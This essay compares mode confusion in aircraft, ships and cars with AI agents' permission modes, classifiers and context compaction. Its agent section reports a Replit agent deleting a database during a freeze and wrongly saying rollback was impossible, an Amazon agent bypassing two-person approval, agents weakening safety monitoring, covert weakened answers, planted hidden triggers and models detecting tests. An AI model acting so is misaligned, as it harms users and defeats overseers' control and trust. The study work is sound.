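Woods and Sarter doubted that telling pilots to look at the labels or call them out would reliably redirect their attention. In Björklund's experiment, pilots made most of their callouts without looking at the labels first, which supports that doubt.

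### Warning of the danger itself

An alert about low speed or approaching terrain doesn't depend on which mode the automation is in or which mode the pilot thinks it is in. The best precedent is the ground proximity warning, which Wiener and Curry credited with a fall in crashes. That fall is evidence from real flights, which most of the display research lacks.

A low-energy alert, like the one the NTSB asked for after the San Francisco crash, could also have warned the crews at Bangalore and Amsterdam, regardless of why their engines were at idle. It would not help a crew whose aircraft was climbing past its assigned altitude at a safe speed.

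It is hard to choose when an alert should sound. Woods and Sarter argue that alarms with a fixed threshold often sound too early, so crews come to see them as a nuisance, or too late for crews to recover. They recommend signals that grow stronger as the situation gets worse. Sarter describes a related alarm that shows whether a failure is possible, probable or certain. When workload was high, it was better than an on-or-off alarm at helping operators decide whether to interrupt what they were doing.

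Automation can also hide a developing problem by compensating for it. If ice reduces the lift on one wing, the autopilot can hold the aircraft level until it reaches the limit of its authority and disconnects. The pilot then takes over an aircraft that is already hard to control. FAA guidance suggests that a sound may be needed before the autopilot disconnects, an approach some specialists call "bark before bite". The sound has to be selective, because an alarm that went off whenever the autopilot moved the tailplane would be constant. An alarm for an extreme movement might have alerted the crew at Nagoya.

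Silent automation is still a problem. Barshi cites Dekker and Woods's 2024 description of some automation as "strong, silent, and wrong". Designers can't rule out every error in a powerful system, but they can design it to show operators what it is doing.

### Making the pilot confirm

A forcing function stops the user from continuing until a problem is corrected. The machine might reject an impossible command, do nothing, or prompt the user to clarify. Sarter and Woods doubted that this would work well in a cockpit. The machine would have to identify what the pilot intended, or there would have to be only one correct action for each intention. Usually neither is true, because the same command can be right or wrong depending on the traffic, the weather and the controller's latest instruction. A machine that can't distinguish these cases has to request confirmation of almost every command,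 often when the pilot is busiest.

Doing nothing can be even worse, as it was when the commander of Emirates 521 pressed the go-around switch on the runway.

Under "management by consent", the automation proposes an action and waits for approval. The 206 airline pilots surveyed in *Automation management strategies* strongly preferred this approach, mainly because it kept them in control. When they were short of time, had a high workload or were dealing with less critical tasks, they leaned more towards letting the automation act unless they intervened.

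Sarter and Woods objected that automation is supposed to reduce pilots' work, and making everyone check every input restores much of it. A later experiment, reported in *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), found a more serious weakness. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents. Every descent contained a conflict, either because the controller's instruction included incompatible goals or because the automation was about to carry it out inappropriately.

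In Olson and Sarter's study, pilots asked to consent to an automated action often failed to detect a conflict and so didn't stop the action, especially under time pressure. They were worse at detecting problems with how the automation would carry out an instruction, and missed these most often when it was going to do more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed the failures to poor feedback and to pilots having difficulty predicting what the system would do. A request for consent is therefore useful only if the pilot can see what will happen after approving it. The same is true of approval prompts from AI agents.

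### What a manufacturer must now demonstrate

The Nagoya crash led the FAA to set up a human factors team, which included Woods and Sarter. In its 1996 report, *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems*, the team recommended that regulators evaluate new cockpit designs for human performance problems. Two certification rules now address much of this recommendation.

The first, 14 CFR 25.1329, covers autopilots, flight directors and autothrottles. The FAA rewrote it in 2006, for the first time since 1964, and the European regulator has a matching rule. The second, 14 CFR 25.1302, covers the equipment that pilots use in the cockpit more generally. The United States adopted it in 2013, after Europe had introduced its own version. To have a new design approved under these rules, a manufacturer must show that:

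- the display indicates the current mode, any armed modes, and any transitions or reversions, because the position of a switch is not enough
- the equipment behaves in a predictable and unambiguous way wherever its behavior matters to the crew, and lets them intervene
- pilots can see the effects of their actions when safety depends on it
- pilots can manage the errors that can reasonably be expected in service, as far as is practicable
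- the flight guidance system helps to keep the aircraft within a safe range of speeds
- the autothrottle creates no hazard when a pilot overrides the thrust levers

The FAA's guidance on the first rule also lists features that have caused trouble, including speed and heading knobs that feel alike and switches that move at a light touch. Rosenkrans describes a DC-9 flight in 2007 on which the first officer cleaned the autopilot panel with a wet wipe, accidentally disengaging altitude hold. The aircraft climbed about 300 feet before the crew corrected it.

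These requirements describe good design but don't specify what share of pilots must notice a mode change or predict its effect. The guidance suggests, for example, boxing or flashing a newly engaged mode for about ten seconds. The 777 on Asiana flight 214 already had this feature, and all three pilots missed it. The rules apply mainly to new designs and significant changes, so they did not require airlines to replace the 777's autothrottle, which regulators had approved in the 1990s.

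After the two 737 MAX crashes, the FAA ordered more specific changes in November 2020. The new software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not activate MCAS if they disagree. It allows only one activation each time the angle becomes too high, and limits how far MCAS can move the stabilizer so pilots can still control the aircraft with the column. The FAA also required an alert when the sensors disagree, revised checklists, and new pilot training, including time in a simulator. The software changes made an unexpected activation much less dangerous, even for a crew that didn't recognize it.

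A month later, Congress passed a law to address the secrecy problem. Manufacturers must now give the FAA details of any system that can change an airliner's flight path or speed without a command from the crew. The requirement covers the kind of indirect mode change that the Lion Air pilots did not know about. But disclosure to a regulator protects a crew only if it leads to a better design, manual or training course.

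### Could a trial on real flights settle it?

Most of the experiments measured how quickly pilots in a simulator noticed a change, or how they rated a display. To find out whether a remedy reduces incidents, researchers would have to compare similar crews with and without it on normal flights. They could compare the number of smaller deviations, which happen often enough for this, since crashes are far too rare.

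At the rates in the Dutch survey, automation surprises would cause about 300 deviations a year in altitude, speed or the like at an airline with 1,000 pilots. If the airline gave half its pilots a new display that halved the rate, that group would have about 75 deviations a year and the other group about 150, a difference much too large to attribute to chance. If the display prevented only 10% of the deviations, the airline would need about five years of data to detect the effect.

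The true rate could be quite different from the survey's. The airline would also have to use flight recorders or trained observers to count deviations, because pilots who know they are testing a new display might report more or fewer problems than they otherwise would. Regulators would have to approve the display before the first flight, so somebody would have to pay for certification without knowing whether the display worked.

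## What happens when the operator is a driver or a ship's crew?

An airline pilot trains on a particular type of aircraft and flies it beside a colleague whose job includes checking the displays. Ship's crews have traditionally learned their equipment on the job, and a driver may get no instruction at all. Automation on ships and in cars usually has fewer modes than automation in aircraft, but operators can still misjudge it. A ship's officers can lose track of which mode a machine is in for more than a day, even when only two of its modes matter.

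### Thirty-three hours on estimated positions

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's speed and heading. The receiver recovered briefly, then stayed in that mode until the ship ran aground off Nantucket at 22:25 the next evening, 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt. NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) puts the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

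The estimated positions did not account for wind and current, which pushed the ship west at about half a nautical mile an hour. The autopilot would normally have corrected for this drift, but it treated the estimates as satellite fixes.

When the receiver changed mode, it chirped for one second. It then showed "SOL", meaning no satellite solution, and "DR", for dead reckoning, in very small letters on a three-inch-high screen. The screen was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch sat. The receiver had a connection for a louder external alarm, but the installer had not used it. For 33 hours the officers read coordinates off this screen to plot the ship's position, and all of them testified that they never saw the letters, though they had seen them on earlier voyages and knew what they meant.

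The receiver also marked its data as invalid. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed the autopilot to check for that mark because the company expected a GPS receiver without a satellite signal to send blank positions. The industry's data standard had no code for dead reckoning, so the two manufacturers handled the problem differently. Someone checking either machine's design alone could easily have missed the fault.

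The officers relied on an alarm that sounded if the receiver's position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 meters. The alarm had usually worked during earlier, shorter losses of signal. This time both positions came from the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed while the ship drifted. Wiener and Curry had warned in 1980 that people come to depend on a backup alarm and stop checking the primary indication, and the NTSB thought that had happened here.

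The human checks had the same weakness. The master required hourly plots on a paper chart, but the officers took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart always matched the electronic map. The separate Loran-C radio navigation receiver would have shown the error. The chief officer testified that he compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to believe, since the ship was probably more than ten miles off course by then. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking.

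Later that evening, the officers could have discovered the error by looking outside. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, 15 miles from the right one. Glare prevented him from identifying it by eye, but he did not tell the master this. The second officer took over the watch at 20:00. About half an hour later, lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, and he acknowledged the reports but did nothing. He never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. The pilots in Björklund's experiment similarly called out modes without looking at the display. Shortly before the ship ran aground, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and the second officer again did nothing.

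The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, their training, the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act. The second officer had received three weeks of on-the-job training with no exam. Better training might have taught him what the alarm could not detect. But knowing what "DR" meant could only help an officer who noticed it. The NTSB concluded that an alarm the crew had to silence would have alerted them shortly after they left port.

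### Who was steering the John S. McCain?

The crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain realized almost at once that something was wrong, but misidentified the problem. At about 04:36 on 21 August 2017, as the ship approached the Singapore Strait, the captain ordered the steering into backup manual mode. Miller, Rose and colleagues write in a ProPublica investigation that he had lost faith in the ship's touch-screen controls after months of mostly false alarms, and wanted more direct control.

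In the normal, computer-assisted mode, sailors at both stations have to press a button before steering passes from one to the other. Backup mode removes this safeguard and lets one station take control by itself, so that sailors elsewhere can still steer if an attack destroys the bridge.

The captain of the USS John S McCain saw that the helmsman was struggling to control both steering and speed, so he ordered the neighboring station, the lee helm, to take over the speed. The transfer began at about 05:20, according to *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, 2018). During the transfer, someone also moved the steering to the lee helm. When the helmsman turned his wheel and nothing happened, he called out a loss of steering. Three minutes and 19 seconds later, the destroyer collided with the tanker Alnic MC. Ten sailors died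 and 48 were injured.

The choice of which station has control is a mode, because it determines what happens when a sailor turns a particular wheel. A small box on both sailors' screens showed which station had control, in green text slightly larger than 12-point type, but neither sailor noticed that the lee helm had control of the steering.

The crew were wrong about two other parts of the system. The ship's two propellers were normally linked, or "ganged", so that one adjustment changed the speed of both, but the transfer had separated them. When an officer ordered a lower speed, the sailor at the lee helm slowed only the left propeller, and the ship turned harder to the left. The captain remembered staring at an indicator that showed the rudders at zero while the ship was turning. He and his second in command kept looking for a steering fault.

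The steering stations also had emergency buttons, each of which transferred steering control to its own station. Many of the crew thought the buttons sent control to the station at the back of the ship. A sailor there pressed his button at 05:23:01 and got control. Seconds later, a sailor on the bridge pressed the button there, meaning to help, and took control away from him. In findings reprinted by PassageMaker, the NTSB concluded that pressing the bridge button when the helmsman first reported the problem would have restored steering and probably avoided the collision.

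Nobody has established exactly how control of the steering moved. The three sailors closest to the controls denied touching anything that could have moved it. The NTSB found no malfunction and thought someone had probably taken control from the lee helm.

The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) gives the probable cause as poor oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. The chief petty officer responsible for training the helmsmen had himself received at most an hour of instruction. The written procedures on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control between stations. ProPublica found that the Navy's technical manual did not mention the button for linking the propellers. The NTSB also found that the touch-screen design made the errors more likely and that the sailors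 were acutely fatigued, especially the one at the lee helm.

The captain's choice of mode was in line with the advice pilots get to switch to more direct control when the automation does something unexpected. But on the McCain, more direct control made the mistake possible. The NTSB recommended that destroyers with this system stay in the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency. The advice to pilots is still sensible, but operators who follow it need to know which protections they give up.

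Many people on the McCain could have checked the helmsman's diagnosis, but the Navy found that senior officers and others on the bridge did not question his report, according to The Maritime Executive. The Navy later decided to fit physical throttles and simpler touch screens to new destroyers and 32 existing ones.

### Drivers who think the car is steering

A partly automated car keeps itself in its lane and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. The simplest mode confusion is to think that the automation is on when it is off, or the reverse. *Group trust dynamics*, a study of people riding together in a Tesla on real roads, recorded an example. The experimenter asked the driver to turn the car's Autopilot driver-assistance system back on. The driver replied, "I thought it was on," then decided that they had probably turned it off themselves.

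In *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience*, eight groups (44%) discussed problems with the car's design. That figure includes complaints besides mode confusion, so it isn't a rate of mode confusion. The researchers thought passengers probably made the confusion worse by distracting the driver.

A status display doesn't help a driver who is looking elsewhere. *Adaptive automation* tested automation that switched itself on and off while drivers were distracted by changing a CD. A bar in the middle of the dashboard showed whether the automation was on, but changing the CD made it hard for drivers to tell whether the car had taken control.

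Drivers can also know the mode without understanding why it changed. Tesla users interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described sudden prompts to take over for no reason they could see. Such a driver will struggle to predict the next prompt.

Other drivers know that the automation is on but think it can do more than it can. The Asiana pilot made the same kind of error about the autothrottle. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, cite earlier research in which drivers of more highly automated cars who trusted the system too much looked at the road less or failed to take over correctly.

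### Forty drivers in a simulator

Monsaingeon and colleagues tested whether a better interface would help. They recruited 40 drivers aged 39 to 65 and randomly assigned them to one of two interfaces. The basic one showed the state of the automation on the instrument display. The other added three kinds of signal:

- a cloud on the display that grew and changed from yellow to red as the automation neared its limits, with a message about the cause and what to do
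- descending notes when the car handed back control, two for steering alone and three for steering and speed
- a steering wheel that stiffened when automatic steering was on, and jerked when it started or stopped

Each driver came once a week for three weeks. The first and last sessions included a 30-minute drive with 20 events, such as bends, traffic jams, worn road markings and patches of fog. The automation handled 16 of these and failed in four, one of each type. In a sharp bend, for example, the car stopped steering but kept controlling its speed, and it started steering again by itself after the bend. Between the two test drives, the drivers practiced each type of event separately.

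The table gives the average distance from the center of the lane after the automation stopped steering and, for traffic jams, the shortest time gap to the vehicle in front. Each cell shows the value for the first drive, then the last.

| Situation | Basic interface | Added signals |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp bend | 0.81 m, 0.65 m | 1.12 m, 0.64 m |
| Erased markings | 1.36 m, 1.14 m | 1.48 m, 1.01 m |
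| Fog | 0.43 m, 0.43 m | 0.30 m, 0.29 m |
| Traffic jam | 2.20 s, 2.20 s | 2.61 s, 2.25 s |

The interface made a significant difference only in fog (p = 0.007), where drivers with the added signals stayed about 14 centimeters closer to the center. In bends and on roads without markings, both groups improved with practice. Nothing changed significantly in traffic jams. The paper's text gives smaller averages for the bends than its table does and swaps the two groups' figures for fog, although its conclusion about fog matches the table.

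Monsaingeon and colleagues concluded that the added signals improved attention, mode awareness and trust in some situations. Drivers also learned more about the automation's limits, but this did not necessarily make them drive better. Sarter and Woods had likewise found pilots who could state a rule but did not apply it. Lane position is an imperfect measure of mode awareness, because a driver may know immediately that the car has stopped steering and still take the bend badly.

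The conditions probably made the drivers look better prepared than ordinary owners. They had all read a tutorial about these four situations and practiced with an experimenter sitting behind them. An event came every 90 seconds, whereas an owner might drive for weeks before meeting one of these limits and have forgotten the manual by then.

### How much does training explain?

| | Airline cockpit | Royal Majesty | John S. McCain | Partly automated car |
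|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the system | Formal course and simulator | On the job, with no exam | Little; the trainer had an hour at most | Often none |
| Modes | More than 20, in hundreds of combinations | Two that mattered: satellite or dead reckoning | Which station steers, normal or backup steering, propellers linked or separate | Three in the simulator study: manual, speed only, speed and steering |
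| Time to notice an error | Often seconds or minutes | 33 hours | Seconds to notice a problem, but not its cause | Varies; the Tesla driver learned of it from the experimenter |
| Second person who checks | A trained pilot | Master and lookouts | Several officers and sailors | Perhaps a passenger, with no duty to check |

Comparing these cases doesn't show how much training matters, because the machines and the time available also differed. In the driver study, practice improved steering in two of the four situations, though the drivers may just have become used to the simulator. In the 737 experiment, experienced pilots made fewer mistakes than trainees on routine tasks but did about as badly on the unusual problems. Training and practice seem to help most with what people do often. The McCain's crew lacked regular practice at splitting the controls, since the helmsman could remember doing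 it only once or twice before.

Even a machine with only two modes can mislead a crew for a day if the mode change is easy to miss and the consequences develop slowly. The cockpit findings about displays and attention therefore carry over well. On both ships, as on Asiana 214, the display showed a correct label and nobody acted on it. People on the Royal Majesty also saw what they expected to see, as pilots do.

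Remedies that rely on a crew carry over less well. A second person helps only if they have independent information, which the Royal Majesty's master lacked, and are willing to question the first person's account, which the McCain's officers did not do. Most drivers have no trained colleague to make callouts or cross-checks. They also have much less time to react than a ship's officer on the open sea, since a car at 90 kilometers an hour covers 25 meters every second. Carmakers therefore have to make mode changes noticeable to a driver who is looking elsewhere and may never have read the manual.

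## In what sense do AI agents have modes?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as a file editor, a web browser or a company's database. The person who sets the task supervises the agent, somewhat as a pilot supervises an autopilot. Agents have named settings that closely match the cockpit idea of a mode. The software around the model can also change how the agent behaves without a command from the user. Training can give a model behaviors that appear only under certain conditions and that nobody has listed, and calling these "modes" can be misleading.

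*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 reported incidents from two public databases. It concludes that the agent's configuration, as well as the model, determines how much a user can find out about a failure and whether they can stop or reverse it. The same model can fail differently on the same task under different settings. The incidents are publicized cases, so they don't show how often agents fail. The paper also notes that research on mode errors and automation surprise dealt with trained operators and machines with fixed functions. An agent's user may have no training and can ask for almost anything.

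### Settings with names

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has six permission modes, which determine what it can do without asking. In a terminal, a status bar shows the active mode, much like the annunciator in a cockpit.

| Mode | Status bar | What happens when the agent tries to act |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | "manual mode on" | Claude Code asks the user before most edits, commands and network access |
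| Accept edits | "accept edits on" | The agent can edit, move and delete files in its working folder without asking |
| Plan | "plan mode on" | The agent explores and proposes changes, and Claude Code normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan |
| Auto | "auto mode on" | Edits in the working folder go ahead, and a second AI model, the classifier, reviews most other actions |
| Don't ask | "don't ask on" | Claude Code refuses anything it would otherwise have asked about |
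| Bypass permissions | "bypass permissions on" | Nearly everything runs immediately |

Users need prior knowledge to interpret some of these labels, as pilots did with "VNAV ALT" on the 747-400. "Don't ask on" is one of the most restrictive modes, though it sounds like permission to do anything. A user who turns on "accept edits" may not expect the agent to delete files.

The same key can also do different things. Shift+Tab normally exits plan mode, but if Claude Code is showing a finished plan and waiting for approval, Shift+Tab approves the plan and the agent starts editing. A user who wants to back out at that point has to press Esc first.

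Plan mode has two versions. If the user started a terminal session with the option of bypassing permissions, Claude Code does not enforce plan mode's blocks. The model still has an instruction not to edit, but any edit it attempts will normally run without a permission prompt. The documentation gives only one status-bar label for plan mode, so the unenforced version looks like what Joshi and colleagues call a hidden mode.

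Even the starting mode varies between versions of Claude Code, with recent ones starting most interactive sessions in auto mode and older ones starting in Manual. Claude Code shows a notice the first time the new default takes effect. A developer with different versions on two computers could easily be surprised, like the 737 pilots whose airline flew three versions of the same software.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, separates two questions. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox mode limits what the agent can technically reach, and the approval policy determines when it has to ask. The main settings are:

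- three sandbox modes: read-only, writing in the workspace, or full access
- three named approval policies: ask before untrusted commands, ask when needed, or never ask
- two possible reviewers of requests: the user or a second agent
- network access for commands, on or off
- three web search settings: stored pages, live pages, or none

That makes up to 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 108 combinations. Users can also write their own approval policy from five on/off categories, which adds 32 policies and raises the total to 1,260. Some combinations don't differ in practice, since it doesn't matter who reviews requests if the agent never makes any. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* also lists reasoning effort as a setting, which multiplies the total again.

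Every tool or credential that a user can give the agent or withhold also doubles the number of possible combinations. Twenty independent on/off settings have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, against about 300 for the example aircraft with 21 modes. The large number isn't necessarily a problem, because a user has to understand only twenty settings if each does one thing regardless of the others. Problems arise when settings interact, as plan mode does with the option to bypass permissions. OpenAI lists six common combinations, and most users probably stick to one of those.

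Some users seem unsure about much simpler matters. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined logs of programmers' chats with AI models and found signs that users were unsure whether the assistant could use the web, run code, remember earlier sessions or access their computer. The logs can't show how common these misconceptions are, because they don't record what users believed. With an agent, these capabilities may also change when someone changes a setting.

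*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex users previously had to choose between frequent approval requests and full access. In the new mode, a separate agent decides, instead of the user, whether an action may cross the sandbox boundary. Anthropic had introduced its auto mode a month earlier (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). A user who sees no requests may think the agent has attempted nothing risky, when in fact the reviewer has been approving its actions.

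### A freeze that was only an instruction

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a company founder, was building software with an agent made by Replit. He had told it several times to make no changes. In posts reprinted by LatestLY, he wrote that the agent "went rogue again during a code freeze" and deleted his live production database. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

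Lemkin thought the freeze was in force, but it seems to have been only an instruction in the conversation. He apparently had no setting that would have blocked the agent from the live data. Tom's Hardware quotes Masad's reply that Replit was "actively working on a planning/chat-only mode" so that users could plan without risking their code. Replit also began separating development databases from production ones automatically.

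He then formed a second false belief when the agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, was impossible. Lemkin later wrote that "the rollback did work". Unlike the Asiana crew, who missed a correct label, Lemkin read the agent's report about its own work, but the report was wrong.

People also misjudge how much authority an agent has. Wang and colleagues describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby. The agent bought a dozen on his card for about $31. In a more serious case, Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. An Amazon cloud service in mainland China was down for roughly 13 hours. In October 2026, OpenAI described cases in which its agents had taken routine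 instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

Claude Code's auto mode has a rule meant to prevent this kind of misreading. A user can lift some of the classifier's blocks in conversation, but only by naming the action and what makes it dangerous. Writing "You can force-push" doesn't let the agent overwrite the shared copy of a program's code unless the user also says which branch, or version, it may overwrite. This makes permission less ambiguous, but a second AI model still has to interpret what the user wrote.

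### Changes the user did not command

Auto mode also pauses if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Approving the next action turns auto mode back on, so a user who thinks they are approving only one command is also letting the classifier decide on later ones.

A bigger change happens when the system replaces the model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that look for dangerous requests. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic would send sensitive cybersecurity questions to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, users of Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, see a notice of the switch and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote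 it. The model menu then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it.

This is a good display by cockpit standards because it announces the change and keeps showing the new state. The change is still hard to predict. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. If the user returns to Fable and the original request is still in the conversation, the system may switch again. The Tesla drivers who got sudden prompts to take over had a similar problem, since they knew the mode had changed but not why.

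If users turn off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation until they decide what to do. Anthropic therefore lets users choose between hearing about a change afterwards and approving it first, the two approaches that Wiener and Curry weighed in 1980.

For developers who connect their own software to the model, automatic switching is off unless they set it up. A blocked request returns a reason for stopping and the code 200, which is the standard web code for success. A program that checks only the code could therefore treat a refusal as a completed request. The autopilot on the Royal Majesty likewise did not check the mark that showed its position data was invalid.

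Under one of these limits, Fable 5 originally gave deliberately weakened answers when its safeguards detected requests about advanced AI development, and it did not tell the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic had disclosed this in a paragraph of a 319-page document and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested within hours. Anthropic apologized and promised to make the safeguard visible, telling developers, "You will see this every time it happens" (quoted by Willison).

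Until then, a researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the question was too hard for the model or a safeguard had intervened. Anthropic had documented this unlabeled mode, as Boeing had documented HOLD, but few users would have read that far. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction. A better display can't settle that disagreement, because it is about what the model should do.

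Some changes come from the agent's limited memory. A model can take in only so much text at once, so an agent on a long job periodically replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. Suppose a user in auto mode writes "don't push", meaning that the agent should not upload its changes to the shared code:

1. The classifier reads this message in the conversation and blocks any attempt to push.
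2. The conversation grows, and compaction removes the message.
3. If the summary leaves out the instruction, the classifier no longer has any record of it.
4. The agent tries to push, which auto mode normally allows, and the upload goes ahead.

The status bar reads "auto mode on" throughout. Anthropic warns that a boundary stated in conversation "can be lost" in this way and advises users to write a deny rule, which the software stores separately. Anthropic doesn't say how often instructions are lost. The risk is greatest on long tasks, when users are least likely to remember exactly what they said at the start.

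### Behavior that nobody listed

Engineers built the switches described so far and can document them. A model can also learn to behave differently under a condition that is not in any list of settings. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard such a condition can be to find, even in the training data.

In one experiment, researchers told a small language model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. They then trained another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones that the original model had written for other users. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when a prompt mentioned any of the other names they tried.

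The ordinary lists seem to matter because they let training separate the effect of the name Michael from the effect of the number task. In the first set of data, the two always appear together. In the ordinary lists, the task appears without Michael and without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. Neither set of data produces the behavior alone, so someone who tested them separately would find nothing wrong.

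Clarke and colleagues planted this condition deliberately, and they worked mainly with small models. They suggest something similar could happen by accident when a company trains one model on the outputs of several specialized ones. The new model might pick up an unwanted trait from one of them and show it only in that model's specialty. Users would have no label or manual describing the trait, and the company might not know about it either.

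A model might also behave differently when it recognizes a test, in which case a company could test an agent thoroughly and still be wrong about how it would behave for customers. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.8 could tell real usage data from artificial recreations of the same tasks 79% of the time, up from 68% for the previous version. Anthropic said that this improvement had not affected the model's behavior.

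Clarke and colleagues cite related research in which the difference in behavior did appear. After developers applied standard remedies to models that had learned to misbehave, the models behaved well on ordinary prompts but misbehaved again on prompts that resembled their original training. A test with only ordinary prompts would have missed the misbehavior.

### Is "mode" the right word?

The word "mode" fits an AI agent's declared settings. They are finite, someone designed them, and a user can in principle find out which one is active. Switching between models also fits, because the system is using one model or another at any given moment. Compaction fits less well, because it changes which instructions the agent still has, and there may be thousands of possible versions.

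One argument against applying the word "mode" to learned behavior is that it would give a language model too many modes for an operator to make use of. Bredereke and Lankenau define a mode as a potential future behavior. A language model's output can depend on every earlier word in a conversation, so under this definition almost every conversation would be a separate mode.

Heymann and Degani's method avoids this by grouping states according to what the operator needs to tell apart. For an agent, the groups might be "will ask before deleting" and "will not ask". But it also requires the designer to check where every possible event leads from each state. Engineers could do this for an autopilot because they wrote its rules, but a trained model has no comparable set of rules to check.

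Learned behavior can also come in degrees. In another of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the training data included examples of cheating on tests, paired with a prompt that asked for cheating. They then asked the model unrelated questions and counted harmful or otherwise misaligned answers. The rate was 15.7% with the original prompt, 9.5% with a prompt that only resembled it, and 4.5% with an ordinary one. There is no obvious point along that scale at which a "misaligned mode" switches on, and most answers were fine even with the original prompt.

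The name Michael looks more like a switch, since the rate was 72% with it and zero with the other names. But the researchers did not try similar names, so they can't say how sharp the boundary is. The agent is also less consistent than an autopilot in vertical speed mode, which holds the selected vertical speed more than 72% of the time. An operator who has seen an agent behave well ten times has some evidence of how likely it is to behave well, but hasn't confirmed which mode it is in.

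Pilots have not always had a complete list of what their aircraft's automation does and when. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and MD-11 pilots' training material left out many of the rules for vertical mode changes. Still, someone at the manufacturer could have produced such a list, which no one can do today for a large trained model.

The term "mode confusion" can also put the blame in the wrong place, because it suggests that the machine did what its mode required and the operator misunderstood it. Lemkin was wrong to think his freeze was secure, but he had given a clear instruction and the agent violated it. Calling this his confusion would be like blaming a pilot for an autopilot that failed to follow the selected altitude. Replit had to fix the agent and its access to the database, not just explain its settings better.

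One reason to keep the word "mode" is that people in these cases make the same mistake pilots do. They expect behavior they have seen in one situation to continue in another, where it doesn't, so the research on how pilots make this mistake is still useful. But "mode" implies that the operator could look up the agent's current state and know what it will do. "Conditional behavior" is a more accurate term for learned behavior, because the operator can only estimate how likely an action is in conditions like the present ones. Tests can provide that estimate only for conditions that someone thought to try.

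## What must an operator see when the modes cannot be listed?

Nobody can list every way an AI agent might behave, but its operator doesn't need such a list. By Heymann and Degani's reasoning, a display only has to separate the states that matter for the operator's task. An example in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, adapted from the company's incident log, shows which states matter for an agent. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (side versions of a program's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

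| What the operator needs to know | In this example |
|---|---|
| What the agent may do | Whether it can delete branches on the shared server |
| What it is trying to achieve | Whether it took "clean up" to include other people's branches |
| What it will do next | Which branches it is about to delete |
| What cannot be undone | Whether anyone has another copy |
| What would make it stop or change course | Whether it would ask before deleting unfinished work |

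The pilots Wiener studied wanted to know what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. They seldom had to ask what it could reach, because an autopilot is connected only to the aircraft. An agent that can run commands and use stored passwords may reach things its user has forgotten about.

Developers' accounts support most of this list. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% had stepped in over a risky or destructive command, perhaps because agents attempt those less often. When asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, developers named firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects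 in more than half of their answers.

### Goals from actions, and actions from goals

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) defined two of these needs mathematically in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, which studied people watching a robot arm reach for an object. A motion is *legible* if the watcher can quickly and confidently infer the goal from it, and *predictable* if it matches what a watcher who knows the goal would expect. This sense of "legible" is narrower than the usual one for automation, which covers what a machine is doing, why, and what it will do next.

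The model assumes that the watcher expects the robot to be efficient. If *C*(*ξ*) is the cost of a path *ξ*, such as its length, then a path is more predictable the less it costs:

predictability(*ξ*) = exp(−*C*(*ξ*))

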